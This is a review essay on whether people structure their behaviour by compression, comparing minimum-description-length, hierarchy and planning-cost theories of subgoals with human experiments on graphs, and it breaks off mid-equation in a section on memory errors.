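# Evidence that people structure their own behavior by compression

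## What compressing behavior means

Human behavior has layers, with smaller actions making up larger ones. In an example from *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy* (Solway, Diuk and colleagues, 2014), turning on the stove is part of boiling water, which is part of cooking pasta. One explanation for why people group their actions as they do is that some groupings let them describe a lot of behavior briefly, and a brief description may be easier to store, learn or use. Cognitive scientists call this compression, in much the same sense as compressing a computer file.

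Do people organize their behavior so that it has a short description? If they do, would an observer who worked out the shortest description of someone's behavior learn the goal and subgoals that person had in mind while acting? An observer can't see goals and subgoals directly. A film of a cook, for example, shows a series of movements but not which of them the cook thinks of as belonging together. Researchers therefore usually infer the grouping from signs such as slow responses and errors, as Correa, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) point out in *Exploring the hierarchical structure of human plans via program generation*.

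### Tasks as graphs

Most of the theory uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn what to do from rewards. A state consists of the parts of the situation that matter to the task. For a cook, one state might be that the pot is in the cupboard, the stove is off, and the onion is whole. An action takes the cook from one state to another. A policy specifies which action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. A task graph is a map of the whole task, with a point for every state and a line for every possible move between states.

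*Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2023) splits "cook dinner" into choosing a recipe, getting the ingredients from the store and preparing the food. In a graph of the store and kitchen tasks, the shopping states have many links to one another, because a shopper can fill the basket in almost any order. The kitchen states are also densely linked, but few links connect the two groups. Each group is a community, which is a set of states with many links inside it and few to the rest of the graph. A bottleneck is a state that most routes between two parts of the graph must pass through, such as leaving the store with everything the recipe needs. A related measure, betweenness centrality, is how often a state lies on shortest paths, averaged over all pairs of start and goal. Every state has a betweenness score, even in a graph with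 no communities or obvious bottleneck.

A task decomposition divides a task into subtasks, each with its own subgoal, an intermediate state that a person aims for on the way to the goal. Bottleneck states are natural candidates for subgoals, but they are properties of the store and the kitchen, so experiments are needed to test whether they match the cook's actual subgoals.

A subroutine is a stored piece of behavior that a person can use as one unit, like "boil water". Reinforcement learning researchers call it an option and define it by the states in which it can start, a rule for when it stops, and a policy to follow in between.

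A chunk is a run of items or movements that a person stores or executes as one unit. Psychologists have used the word loosely. Gobet, Lloyd-Kelly and Lane (2016), in *What's in a Name?*, found that a chunk is a piece of factual knowledge in one well-known computer model of the mind and a condition-action rule in another. They also distinguish deliberate chunking, where someone consciously groups material to memorize it, from automatic chunking, which happens without awareness as a person gains experience.

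### Description length, with an example

Description length is the number of bits or symbols it takes to write something down in a given code. Any regularity in data makes a shorter description possible. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald compares two strings of 10,000 binary digits. One repeats 0001, so a one-line program can print it. The other records tosses of a fair coin and almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself.

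The minimum description length rule, or MDL, turns this into a way of choosing among hypotheses. For data D, choose the hypothesis H that minimizes

L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(H) is the length of the hypothesis and L(D|H) is the length of the data when written with the hypothesis's help. Without the first term the winner would simply be a hypothesis with the data copied into it. For behavior, H is a stock of subroutines and D is the record of what someone did.

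Suppose a cook makes pasta, rice, potatoes and boiled eggs, and each dish takes five steps. Four moves are possible at every step, so specifying each step takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A flat description of all twenty steps, with no subroutines, takes 40 bits.

All four dishes start with the same three steps: fill the pot, put it on the burner, light the burner. Defining these once as a subroutine, "boil water", takes 3 × 2 = 6 bits. Each dish then needs only three choices, the call to the subroutine and two more steps. But the call increases the number of symbols from four to five, so each choice now takes log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. The twelve choices for all four dishes take 27.86 bits, and the 6 bits for the definition bring the total to 33.86.

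If a salad and a sandwich, which involve no boiling, replace the potatoes and eggs, the pasta and rice still take three choices each, but the other two dishes take five each. Each of the sixteen choices requires 2.32 bits. The total rises to 43.15 bits, more than with no subroutine, because the call shortens only two dishes but increases the bits needed for every remaining choice in all four.

| Dishes that start with "boil water" | Bits to define the subroutine | Choices across the four dishes | Total bits |
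| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No subroutine in use | 0 | 20 at 2 bits | 40 |
| Four | 6 | 12 at 2.32 bits | 33.86 |
| Three | 6 | 14 at 2.32 bits | 38.51 |
| Two | 6 | 16 at 2.32 bits | 43.15 |

The second question already matters here. A cook who boils water for only two dishes may well think "first, boil some water", but an observer who goes by the shortest description would conclude that the cook has no such unit.

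The example simplifies the counting rule of Solway and colleagues, under which a subroutine adds bits to a choice only in states where the subroutine can start. If the cook can call "boil water" only at the first step of a dish, the two-dish total is 39.29 bits, slightly under the flat description's 40, so even the rarely used subroutine now shortens the description. Adding one bit to mark where the subroutine ends makes the flat description shorter again.

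Grünwald treats this as a general problem for the simple two-part rule, because the same hypothesis can be long in one code and short in another, so the method risks becoming arbitrary. Switching between general-purpose programming languages provably changes the length of the shortest description of any data by at most a constant. That constant is negligible for very long records, but it can matter for a record as short as twenty steps of cooking. So the claim that people minimize description length has little testable content until someone specifies the code.

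### What a person might compress

The data could be a remembered sequence, a plan or set of plans, or the mapping from states to actions, and researchers have used the word "compression" for all of them. (Machine learning has a similar muddle. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, note that some theories of neural networks measure compression in the weights and others in the internal representations.)

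Memory for a sequence is the simplest case. In an example from Gobet and colleagues, someone who has to remember 0000011110010011 can convert it from binary to decimal and remember 1939 instead, which is shorter and still lets them recover every digit.

Compressing a plan means shortening the instructions for reaching a goal. In the experiment on written programs, Correa and colleagues had people program a robot that walks over a grid and switches on lights. One solution takes 18 actions and includes the same run of four actions three times. A programmer can define that run once, using four instructions, and call it three times, using three more. With the six other actions, the program has 13 instructions. Solway and colleagues consider a whole set of plans at once, where a subroutine can shorten the total instructions even if no single plan repeats anything. The cooking example is of this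 kind.

The mapping from states to actions is usually measured by policy complexity, the mutual information between states and actions. In *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, Wu and Sims (2026) explain this as how strongly the choice of action depends on the state. With four equally likely states, policy complexity is 2 bits if each state has its own action and zero if the person does the same thing in all four.

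This kind of compression usually loses information. A person who simplifies a policy ignores differences between states and may earn less reward as a result, whereas "boil water" reproduces the original steps exactly. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, model people as trading reward against complexity, and as biased toward the actions they choose most often overall. Liu and Gershman (2025), in *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, add that people may save effort by considering only some of the available actions.

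A sequence of actions can have a short description without coming from a simple policy, and vice versa. A line cook who plates, sauces, garnishes and serves, in that order, a thousand times a night leaves a record with a very short description. Yet each action depends entirely on the state of the plate, so the cook's policy complexity is 2 bits, the maximum for four actions. Someone who picked among the same four actions at random, without looking at the plate, would have a policy complexity of zero and would leave a record that nobody could compress. Evidence that people simplify their policies is therefore not necessarily evidence that they build subroutines.

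### Storage cost and planning cost

A short description saves storage. Finding a plan takes computation, and a way of dividing a task can reduce either the storage or the computation without much affecting the other.

Tomov, Yagati and colleagues (2020), in *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning*, give an extreme case. In a task graph with a billion states, a planner that searches outward from the start needs on the order of a billion units of time and memory. If the planner instead has a nine-level map that groups neighboring states into clusters, those clusters into larger ones, and so on, it can work out its first moves in about 19 units (ten, the ninth root of a billion, plus one for each level) and fill in the rest on the way. This map takes up about as much long-term storage as a flat one, so nearly all of the gain is in planning.

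Correa and colleagues measure the effort of planning as the running time of a search algorithm. They imagine someone who leaves work to post a letter and has no route to the post office in mind. Heading first for a familiar café, as a subgoal, may make the route easier to find. How much a subgoal helps depends on how the person searches. On a small grid, aiming first for the midpoint of the path made two systematic search methods faster, but it made a random walk slower because a random walk often reaches the goal without passing through the midpoint.

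Solway and colleagues prove that the division with the shortest code also minimizes the typical number of trial-and-error attempts needed to discover a solution, but they assume that a person faces many tasks and can reuse subroutines across them. The café can be a useful subgoal even on a trip the walker makes only once. In the cooking example, a subroutine used for a single dish raises the total to 47.8 bits, so someone minimizing only description length would not define it. An observer who relies on compression can therefore miss a subgoal that made a single trip easier to plan, because it leaves no repetition in the record.

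### How strong the claim is

"People compress their behavior" can mean three things, each of which needs different evidence. It can mean that their behavior looks as if they had compressed it, that they hold compressed representations, or that they choose structures because those structures are short.

Solway and colleagues claim that people end up with something close to the best hierarchy, but they say they do not think people literally compute it. A learner can match a principle without using it, and the causes can be quite mundane. In *Learning to Decompose*, Li and McClelland (2025) trained neural networks to predict shortest paths through graphs. Where several paths were equally short, they appeared equally often in training. The networks still came to favor paths through states with high betweenness centrality, which people also favor as subgoals. Networks that learned from random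 walks did not acquire this preference. The effect was small, and it concerns betweenness rather than description length.

Good performance alone does not show whether people hold compressed representations in memory. Norris, Kalm and Hall (2019), in *Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory*, asked why people remember word lists better when the lists contain familiar groups. People might store each group in a compact form, or they might store every word as usual and use long-term knowledge to repair the faded ones. Compact storage should also improve memory for the other words on the list by leaving more room for them, whereas repair should help only the familiar groups. The results for pairs of words fitted repair and those for triples fitted compression, so the answer depends on the material even within one kind of task.

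To show that people choose a structure because it is short, an experimenter has to separate shortness from what usually accompanies it, such as fewer steps, easier planning or familiarity. The cleanest evidence of this type comes from a related topic, how people explain data. In *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making*, Piasini, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed people a cloud of dots and asked which of two shapes it came from. People favored the simpler shape, even when the instructions asked only which shape was closer and the preference could only reduce their accuracy. This preference for simple explanations may or may not extend to how people arrange their own actions. Correa and colleagues found that when people write plans as programs, they do favor short ones, but they also reuse subroutines more than program length alone would predict.

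An observer who wants to recover intentions does not need the claim about choice. If a cook thinks in terms of "boil water" only because a recipe book put it that way, a method that finds "boil water" has still found the right unit. But the "as if" claim is too weak for this purpose. If a hundred people leave a building by its only door, the shortest description of their movements will probably include "go to the door" as a unit, though quite possibly none of them thought about the door.

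## Theories of the best way to divide a task

Several theories predict that people will treat a building's only door as a subgoal. A walker who stores "go to the door" can reuse it on every trip out of the building, which shortens the description of those trips. Splitting the map at the door may also give a simpler picture of the building, and heading for the door first can make a route quicker to work out. These reasons often favor the same subgoals, so researchers need cases where the reasons favor different subgoals to tell which one explains people's behavior.

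### Scoring a hierarchy by the behavior it fits

Solway and colleagues treat choosing a hierarchy as a statistical problem. Each candidate model is a hierarchy, meaning a set of subroutines that a person might have. The data are the best solutions to a set of tasks, written as a list of states with the move the person makes in each. The best hierarchy is the one that makes those data most probable.

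A hierarchy divides the task graph into connected regions. Each region has one subroutine for every outside state that is a single move away, and that state is the subroutine's subgoal. A person can call a subroutine at the start of a task or on entering the region, and then follows its fixed route until they leave the region. Each task has its own top-level policy for choosing between ordinary moves and subroutines, but the subroutines stay the same across tasks.

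The evidence for a hierarchy M, given the data D, is

P(D|M) = Σ P(D|π, M) P(π|M),

where the sum runs over every complete set of policies π that someone with that hierarchy could have. Two assumptions make this easy to work out. All sets of policies are equally likely beforehand, and every policy is deterministic, so it either reproduces the data exactly (probability 1) or fails to (probability 0). The evidence is then just the share of possible policies that agree with the data.

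We can find that share without listing the policies, by starting with all of them and going through the data one move at a time. If a state offers k ordinary moves and m subroutines, and the data determine a top-level choice there, only one of the k + m options remains, so the share shrinks by a factor of k + m. If the data determine a choice inside a subroutine, the share shrinks by a factor of k, because subroutines can't call other subroutines. The first step of a new subroutine determines one choice of each type, so the share shrinks by a factor of k(k + m). A move that follows from choices already determined leaves the share unchanged.

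The savings come from that last case. Once the data have determined a subroutine's route, later tasks only have to specify the call to it. The top-level policy can also take any value in the states the subroutine covers, so more policies are consistent with the data.

For example, suppose someone makes two trips from the same chair to different places outside the room. The door is four moves away, and three moves are possible at each step. Inside the room, each trip requires four choices among three moves if there is no subroutine, so 1/3⁸ of policies fit both trips. With a "go to the door" subroutine, each trip requires one choice among four options, and the four choices among three moves that make up the route to the door are counted only once. The share of policies that fit is then 1/(4² × 3⁴).

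| | No subroutine | "Go to the door" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of policies that fit both trips | 1 in 6,561 | 1 in 1,296 |
| Code length | 12.68 bits | 10.34 bits |
| Average random attempts to find each part | 81 for each trip | 81 for the route to the door, then 4 for each trip |

The second row follows from the first. The best code for something with probability P uses −log₂ P bits, so the hierarchy with the most evidence also gives the shortest code. Written as a sum over the moves in the data, the code length is

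L = Σ [rᵢ log₂(kᵢ + mᵢ) + uᵢ log₂ kᵢ],

where rᵢ is 1 if move i settles a top-level choice and 0 otherwise, and uᵢ does the same for a choice inside a subroutine. This is nearly the minimum description length rule. The sum includes the cost of writing down each subroutine, but it leaves out the cost of recording which states belong to which region.

The third row is about discovery. If a share p of the possible policies is correct, a person who guesses at random needs 1/p attempts on average. Multiplying the attempts in each column gives 81 × 81 = 6,561 and 81 × 4 × 4 = 1,296, the same numbers as in the first row, which links short codes to easy discovery. In the proof by Solway and colleagues, the typical number of attempts is the geometric mean per task or subtask, an average based on multiplying. Minimizing this mean does not necessarily minimize the total number of attempts. Needing 4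 attempts on one task and 400 on another gives the same geometric mean as needing 40 on both, but about five times the total.

As with "boil water", the extra option has a drawback. A task that starts in the room and never leaves it now begins with a choice among four options instead of three, which multiplies the share by 3/4. In the example, "go to the door" is worth having only if the person also has no more than five such tasks.

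### Rooms, disks and assumptions

The main illustration in *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy* is a grid of four rooms connected by doorways, where the tasks are to find the shortest path from each state to every other. The best hierarchy divides the grid at the doorways and gives each room two subroutines, one for each door. Among the four hierarchies that Solway and colleagues compared for this grid, the geometric mean number of attempts ranged from 685 for the best to 65,947 for the worst.

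They also simulated learners on a single task in the grid. A learner with subroutines that led to doorways found the shortest path much sooner than one with no subroutines. A third learner was much slower than either because its subroutines led into corners and so rarely helped.

The same analysis works for puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves three disks among three pegs, one at a time, and may never put a disk on a smaller one. There are 27 legal arrangements. The largest disk can move between two pegs only when both smaller disks are on the remaining peg. So for any two pegs, only one move connects the arrangements with the largest disk on one to those with it on the other. The best hierarchy has three regions, one for each position of the largest disk, and its subroutines move the smaller disks out of the way.

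Some Tower of Hanoi problems have two equally short solutions, one that crosses a single boundary between regions and one that crosses two. Solway and colleagues predicted that people would prefer the first. This prediction requires the extra assumption that holding subgoals in memory takes effort.

The calculations assume that moves are reversible and always work, that every pair of start and goal counts equally, and that there are only two levels, the top-level policy and the subroutines. The proofs don't depend on these assumptions, so they also cover deeper hierarchies and other sets of tasks. The assumption that the best solutions are already known is much harder to drop, because those solutions are the data.

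The result can also depend on which route is chosen when two are equally short, because a person can reuse a subroutine only by taking the same route every time. For some sets of shortest paths through the four rooms, the best hierarchy had an extra region consisting of one state near the middle of a room. Solway and colleagues regard this as a nuisance. To avoid it, they sampled 100,000 sets of paths and used the one whose traffic over each connection was closest to the average over all shortest paths.

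An observer can't infer a real person's subgoals just from what makes the description of their behavior shorter. If someone always happens to cross a room at the same spot, treating that spot as a subgoal shortens the description, whether or not they ever aimed for it.

### Describing the search instead of the solution

McNamee, Wolpert and Lengyel, in *Efficient state-space modularization for planning*, object that people who already know the best route for every task would not need subroutines to find one. They propose an alternative that needs only the task graph. It describes the paths a planner considers while searching for a solution, rather than the best solutions themselves. As a worst case, they assume a planner that wanders through its mental map at random until it reaches the goal.

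A path with probability p has a description length of −log p. Averaging over every path the random planner might take from a start s to a goal g gives

L(s, g) = Σ Nᵥ Hᵥ,

where Nᵥ is the expected number of visits to state v before reaching the goal, and Hᵥ is the uncertainty about the next move from v. With n equally likely moves, Hᵥ is log n.

For example, suppose three places, A, B and C, lie in a row, and a planner has to get from A to C. There is only one move from A, so it adds 0 bits. There are two moves from B, so each visit adds 1 bit. A random planner visits B twice on average before reaching C, so the description length is 2 bits. Under the counting rule of Solway and colleagues, the same trip takes 1 bit with no subroutines, because the best solution passes through B only once. Distance alone adds nothing in either scheme, so a one-way corridor with no choices has a description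 length of zero, however long it is.

McNamee and colleagues divide the graph into regions, which they call modules. The planner first finds a sequence of regions that leads to the goal and then works out the steps inside each. The best division minimizes the total description length of planning across regions and within them. Smaller regions simplify the planning within each one but complicate the planning across them, because there are more of them.

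This theory leaves out the cost of storing the division itself because that cost is small next to the planning costs in the graphs studied, and because it falls on long-term memory, whereas planning strains working memory. So although the theory uses the term "description length", it is a theory of planning cost, and evidence for it would not show that people store their behavior in a compact form.

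The paper's supplement compares the two theories on two graphs of 16 states each. The first is an open space with no walls. Solway and colleagues' theory leaves it whole, but the planning theory of McNamee and colleagues divides it, because even a uniform space is easier to search in parts. The second graph has two rooms and a corridor. The planning theory makes the corridor a separate region, while Solway and colleagues' theory produces two regions, and some of the states in between could belong to either one equally well.

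Each theory's division scores better on that theory's own measure. The divisions of Solway and colleagues have higher log evidence, by 168 on the open space and 33 on the graph with the corridor. On the second graph, the rival division shortens the description of the best paths by an average of 182 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) under the measure McNamee and colleagues use. Two theories can therefore both be based on minimizing description length and still lead to different subgoals.

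McNamee and colleagues offer fairly indirect support from human behavior. In an earlier experiment, students in Toronto imagined walking between places on their campus. This took them less time than walking would have, and the ratio of walking time to imagined time grew with the length of the route. The theory gives a similar curve for how much a good division shortens the description of a route. But McNamee and colleagues had no detailed map of the campus, so they computed their curve for streets in Soho, London, and compared only the shapes of the two curves. Other theories of hierarchical planning might well give a similar curve.

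### Description length as a prior over subgoals

Both theories so far choose how to divide the whole graph. In *Divide et impera*, Maisto, Donnarumma and Pezzulo (2015) instead describe a planner that uses description length to help choose individual subgoals as it plans. In a four-room test, it needed fewer inference steps and found more compact control programs than an equivalent planner without subgoals.

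Donnarumma, Maisto and Pezzulo (2016), in *Problem Solving as Probabilistic Inference with Subgoaling*, apply the idea to the Tower of Hanoi and give the formula. Call a starting state sᵢ, a policy πⱼ and the state sₖ where it ends up a program, and let ℓₖ(sᵢ, πⱼ) be the program's length in bits. The prior probability that sₖ is a useful subgoal is

P(sₖ) ∝ Σᵢ Σⱼ 2^(−ℓₖ(sᵢ, πⱼ)).

Each extra bit halves a program's contribution to a state's prior, so a state gets a high prior if many policies lead to it by short programs. The planner draws a candidate subgoal from this distribution, plans a way to it, draws another, and continues until it reaches the goal. It repeats this process several times and picks the best plan. Because the distribution is only a prior, the planner can still choose an improbable subgoal if it solves the problem.

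In the Tower of Hanoi, the highest prior, 0.0465, belongs to each of the six arrangements that are one move away from having all the disks on one peg. The six bottleneck arrangements, from which the largest disk can move, each have a prior of 0.0355, slightly below the 0.037 that each of the 27 arrangements would get from an even split. At least in this puzzle, a state's individual prior is a poor guide to where the bottlenecks are. Donnarumma and colleagues nevertheless report that their method reproduces people's sensitivity to the puzzle's communities, because the priors also imply a measure of distance between states.

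The prior also takes a lot of computation because the puzzle allows about 10¹² policies, although the same researchers found in earlier work that a sample of 100,000 gave a good approximation. To explain why people struggle with moves that seem to lead away from the goal, the researchers replace this prior with one based on how similar an arrangement looks to the goal. So even in this theory, description length explains people's successes better than it explains their characteristic mistakes.

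### Inferring regions from the map

Tomov and colleagues start from the environment instead of from behavior. They propose that people assume the world has hidden regions, or clusters, and infer them from the connections they observe. A good division, in their view, has a few small regions, with many connections inside each and few between them.

They turn this into a recipe for generating a task graph at random:

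1. Assign the states to regions with a rule called the Chinese restaurant process. Each new state usually joins an existing region, with larger regions more likely to attract it, but sometimes starts a new one.
2. Decide at random which regions have a direct route between them. For each such pair, pick one state from each region and connect them with a bridge.
3. Connect every pair of states within a region with probability p.
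4. Connect every other pair of states in different regions with probability pq, where q is between 0 and 1, so that these connections are rarer.

A person sees only the finished graph G and has to work backward to the hierarchy H. By Bayes' rule,

P(H|G) ∝ P(G|H) P(H).

Taking logarithms turns this into the minimum description length rule. The most probable hierarchy H minimizes −log₂ P(H) − log₂ P(G|H), where the first term is the number of bits needed to describe the regions and the second is the number needed to describe the connections.

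For example, a graph might have eight states in two groups of four, with every pair inside a group connected and a single connection between the groups. With Tomov and colleagues' settings, describing this graph as one region takes roughly 33 bits and describing it as two takes roughly 23, which makes the two-region hierarchy about a thousand times more probable. Tomov and colleagues therefore also have a compression theory, but they compress the map, whereas Solway and colleagues compress the trips that people make on it.

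The model can also use information about tasks and rewards, in addition to connections. One extension assumes that a task is less likely to start and end in different regions, so if someone often travels between two states, the model tends to put both in the same region. Another assumes that states in the same region have similar rewards. Someone who finds one rewarding state should then expect others in its region to be rewarding, and a sharp change in rewards can create a boundary that the connections alone would not. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that similar rewards should be irrelevant to someone who only wants to plan efficiently.

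They list both extensions as predictions that can't be derived from the theory of Solway and colleagues, because it has a fixed set of tasks and no rewards. This seems right about rewards but a little unfair about tasks. The published calculations use every pair of states equally, but the framework works with any set of tasks, and a different set would change the data and perhaps the best hierarchy. Experiments that vary rewards would therefore separate the theories more cleanly than experiments that vary tasks.

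The theory of Tomov and colleagues also allows for differences between people. Each simulated participant draws one hierarchy at random, with more probable hierarchies drawn more often, so two people with the same experience can divide the same town differently. The simple map leads to some detours, because the planner crosses between two regions only by the bridge and does not use any other connection, even a shortcut straight to the goal.

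### Choosing subgoals that make planning cheaper

In their work on utility and computational cost, Correa and colleagues define good subgoals as those that let a person find good plans with little computation. They don't require a short description of anything. Their theory has three levels, and the value of each depends on the one below.

At the lowest level, a search algorithm finds a path π from state s to subgoal z and takes time t to do so. The expected value of heading for z is

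R(s, z) = Σ P(π, t | s, z) [−|π| − t],

where |π| is the length of the path. A longer path and a longer search both count against the subgoal. At the next level, the person chooses a sequence of subgoals from a set Z on the way to the final goal g:

V(s, g) = max [R(s, z) + V(z, g)],

where the maximum is over every z in Z and also g itself, and V(g, g) = 0. Including g means that the person can always ignore the subgoals and plan straight to the end. At the top level, the value of the whole set is its average over the tasks that the person might face:

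V(Z) = Σ p(s, g) V(s, g).

The best task decomposition is the set Z with the highest value.

*Resource-rational Task Decomposition to Minimize Planning Costs* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper on the theory, gives a simple example on an open grid. Breadth-first search, which examines states in order of their distance from the start, examined 49 states before finding the goal, and 26 with one well-placed subgoal. If stopping at the subgoal adds no steps to the path, the value of the trip rises by 23. A\* search, which uses an estimate of the remaining distance to try promising states first, went from 28 states to 13.

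Two short searches can take less computation than one long one, so a subgoal, such as reaching a café on the way to the post office, can be useful even for a single trip.

The search algorithm also changes which subgoals are best. When Correa and colleagues allowed three subgoals in the Tower of Hanoi, breadth-first search did best with one bottleneck state and two states near it, while A\* search did best with three bottleneck states spread over the puzzle's three communities. Random search gains nothing from subgoals on any graph, and on a small grid the midpoint slowed it down. To get predictions for random search, Correa and colleagues therefore had to require it to use a subgoal and rank the states by how little they slowed the search.

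This makes the theory harder to test than it looks. Planning happens mostly in the head, so researchers can't tell from people's moves which states they considered before moving. A researcher who may choose the algorithm after seeing the data has a lot of freedom to fit whatever subgoals people report. But the theory does explain why the same person might use different subgoals in a familiar city and in a fog, where there is little to guide the search. The compression theories don't obviously explain that difference, since the streets and the best routes are the same.

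Finding the best subgoals by trying every possible set takes more computation than solving the task itself. Correa and colleagues suggest that people use a shortcut, such as favoring states that often appear on good routes, which would give a rough estimate of betweenness centrality.

### Where the theories agree and disagree

Researchers had mostly compared these theories on a few hand-picked graphs. Correa and colleagues instead used all 11,117 connected graphs of eight states with two-way moves. For each graph, they used each theory to score the eight states as subgoals. They then calculated the correlation between each pair of theories' scores and averaged it over the graphs.

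The comparison included the theories of Solway and colleagues and Tomov and colleagues, and three versions of the planning-cost theory, which used breadth-first search, random search and iterative deepening. Iterative deepening searches to a depth of one move, then starts over with a depth of two, then three, and so on. This repeats a lot of work, but the planner has to remember only the path it is trying. The comparison also included simpler measures, including betweenness centrality and degree centrality, which is a state's number of neighbors.

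Planning cost with iterative deepening gave nearly the same subgoals as betweenness centrality. Planning cost with random search resembled degree centrality. The other three theories (planning cost with breadth-first search, Solway and colleagues' theory, and Tomov and colleagues' theory) did not closely resemble one another or anything else. So the choice of search algorithm can matter as much as the choice between planning cost and compression.

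Some of the disagreement may come from how Correa and colleagues translated the theories. The two compression theories produce regions, not subgoals, and when a path crosses from one region to another, either the last state of the first or the first state of the second could be the subgoal. Correa and colleagues scored the theory of Solway and colleagues by giving every state on a boundary a 1 and every other state a 0. This works well when the bottleneck is a connection between two states. When the bottleneck is a single state, it has to go in one region or the other, and its neighbors across the boundary get the same score as it does.

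They also excluded trivial divisions where they could, such as leaving the graph whole, although the original theory allows and sometimes favors them. A low correlation therefore shows that these versions of the theories differ, but the underlying ideas may differ less. The comparison also leaves out the theories of McNamee and colleagues and of Maisto and colleagues.

The theories mostly agree on the classic graphs. One of these graphs, from an experiment by Solway and colleagues, has two groups of five states joined by a single connection. Solway and colleagues' theory, the theory of Tomov and colleagues, betweenness centrality, and planning cost with iterative deepening all favor the two states at the ends of that connection. People generally choose those states too, which supports all four theories about equally. The result is evidence against the idea that people treat all states alike,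 but it gives no reason to prefer compression to planning cost.

The version of the planning theory based on breadth-first search fails on this graph. Correa and colleagues found that no subgoal made the search more efficient there, so this version predicts that people would use none. But the experiment asked people where they would put a bus stop, and a bottleneck is a sensible choice even if they never use it as a subgoal. Correa and colleagues suggest that the answers may reflect something other than how people divide a task for planning.

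People may also name bottlenecks simply because they pass through them often and remember them well. In pilot studies, Correa and colleagues found that the states people visited most were also those identified by betweenness centrality and by planning cost with iterative deepening. They had to add extra short trips to the main experiment to distinguish the effect of familiarity from the predictions of these two measures.

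Graphs are more informative when they have no obvious bottleneck, or have one that the theories treat differently. Correa and colleagues show an eight-state graph with no clear communities, where the theory of Tomov and colleagues spreads its predictions over many states. Betweenness centrality and iterative deepening still clearly favor two states from which every other state is at most two moves away. When people reported their subgoals on 30 randomly chosen graphs, planning cost with iterative deepening predicted their answers better than either compression theory, and betweenness centrality did better still.

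## Experiments in which people watch sequences

Communities and bottlenecks can shape people's behavior only if people notice them. One way to test whether they do is to remove the task, show people a long sequence of images, and ask where it seems to break.

In *Neural representations of events arise from temporal community structure*, Schapiro, Rogers and colleagues (2013) built their sequences from a graph of 15 images in three communities of five, with each image linked to exactly four others. In each community, three images link to all four other members. The other two, the boundary images, each link to those three and to one image in a neighboring community. Of the graph's 30 links, 27 are within communities.

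The order of the images followed a random walk, so the next image was equally likely to be any of the current image's four neighbors. Thirty people watched and pressed a key whenever they felt a natural breaking point. Although they never saw the graph or heard that it had communities, they pressed significantly more often when the sequence crossed into a new community than when it stayed in the same one.

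The equal probabilities matter because people often perceive a break where an unlikely item comes next. *Network architectures supporting learnability* (Zurn and Bassett, 2020) gives the example of a baby who finds the edges of words by noticing which syllables rarely follow one another. In the image sequences, every transition is equally likely, whether or not it crosses a boundary. Someone who had perfectly learned only which images follow which would therefore have no reason to press more at a boundary.

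A crossing might also feel like a break to someone who had learned nothing, because it brings in an image that viewers haven't seen for a while. Only one step in ten crosses a boundary on average, so viewers keep seeing the images of one community and none of the others. Schapiro and colleagues therefore also used Hamiltonian paths, which visit each image exactly once, so that no image recurs within a path. People still pressed more at the crossings.

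Tomov and colleagues simulated this experiment with artificial viewers that infer regions from the graph and press a key whenever the region changes. The simulation produced the same pattern, but they say the theories of Solway and colleagues and of McNamee and colleagues could also explain it. So the key presses show that people learn the communities, but they don't help much in choosing between theories.

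*Subconscious mental categories help brain sort through everyday experiences* (Princeton University, 2013) reports that images from the same community produced similar patterns of activity in a brain scanner. The effects appeared in the hippocampus and in associative areas of the frontal and temporal lobes. Schapiro attributes the similarity to the brain using overlapping groups of neurons for the parts of one event.

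Images from the same community also appear close together in time, which could make slow brain signals look alike. *Incidental learning of predictive temporal context within cortical representations of visual shape* (Kakaei and Braun, 2024) controlled for this. Eight people saw 15 rotating objects about 200 times each over three days, in an order based on the same kind of graph. Of 758 brain regions, 27 were sensitive to the communities. In 11 regions that distinguish individual objects, mostly along the visual pathway, objects from the same community produced more similar activity. But in 12 other regions, half of them in the frontal cortex, objects from the same community produced less similar activity. So the brain does not simply merge the members of a community.

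### Slower responses at the boundaries

Lynn, Kahn and colleagues (2020), in *Abstract representations of events arise from mental errors in learning and memory*, measured how quickly people responded to each item in a sequence, rather than asking for "natural breaking points", which invites people to look for some. A fast response suggests that the person expected the item. Participants saw a row of five squares, one or two of them red, and pressed the matching keys. For each participant, the researchers randomly assigned the 15 possible combinations to the 15 points of a graph, then used a random walk on the graph to generate a sequence of 1,500 items.

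The 173 people who responded to sequences from a graph with three communities were 35 milliseconds slower when the sequence crossed between communities. This figure is adjusted for practice, the awkwardness of some key combinations, and how recently the item had appeared. Responses were also 23 milliseconds slower overall on a lattice, a 3 × 5 grid with its edges joined up, than on the graph with communities, even though every transition on both graphs had probability 1/4.

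In a second experiment, 120 people responded to sequences that were mostly random walks but included short Hamiltonian stretches. People slowed by 36 milliseconds at crossings in those stretches, where recency can't easily account for the effect. Zurn and Bassett note that an ideally rational learner would estimate every transition correctly, and so would show neither the slowing at crossings nor the difference between graphs.

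### Memory errors that blur the graph

Lynn and colleagues explain the slowing by supposing that people count how often each item follows another, but sometimes make mistakes. Whenever item j appears, a person adds to the count for "i, then j", where i is the previous item. Without mistakes, the counts would eventually give the true transition matrix A, whose entry Aᵢⱼ is the probability that j follows i. But people sometimes misremember the previous item, and add to the count for an item from Δt steps further back instead.

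To work out how often each error should occur, Lynn and colleagues assume that the brain balances two costs. One is inaccuracy, which they measure as the average size of Δt. The other is the complexity of a precise memory, which they measure as negative entropy, so a memory that always picks out exactly the right moment costs the most. If Q(Δt) is the probability of an error of size Δt, the total cost is

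F(Q) = β Σ Q(Δt) Δt + Σ Q(Δt) log Q(Δt),

where β is the weight on accuracy. At the minimum, with the probabilities summing to 1, βΔt + log Q(Δt) must be the same for every Δt. The probability of an error therefore falls exponentially with its size:

P(Δt) = (1 − e^(−β)) e^(−βΔt).

An item credited by an error of size Δt really came Δt + 1 steps before the current one. The probability of getting from i to j in that many steps is an entry of the matrix A^(Δt+1). Over a long sequence, the person's expectations therefore settle at

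Â = Σ P(Δt) A^(Δt+1) = (1 − e^(−β)) A (I − e^(−β)A)^(−1),

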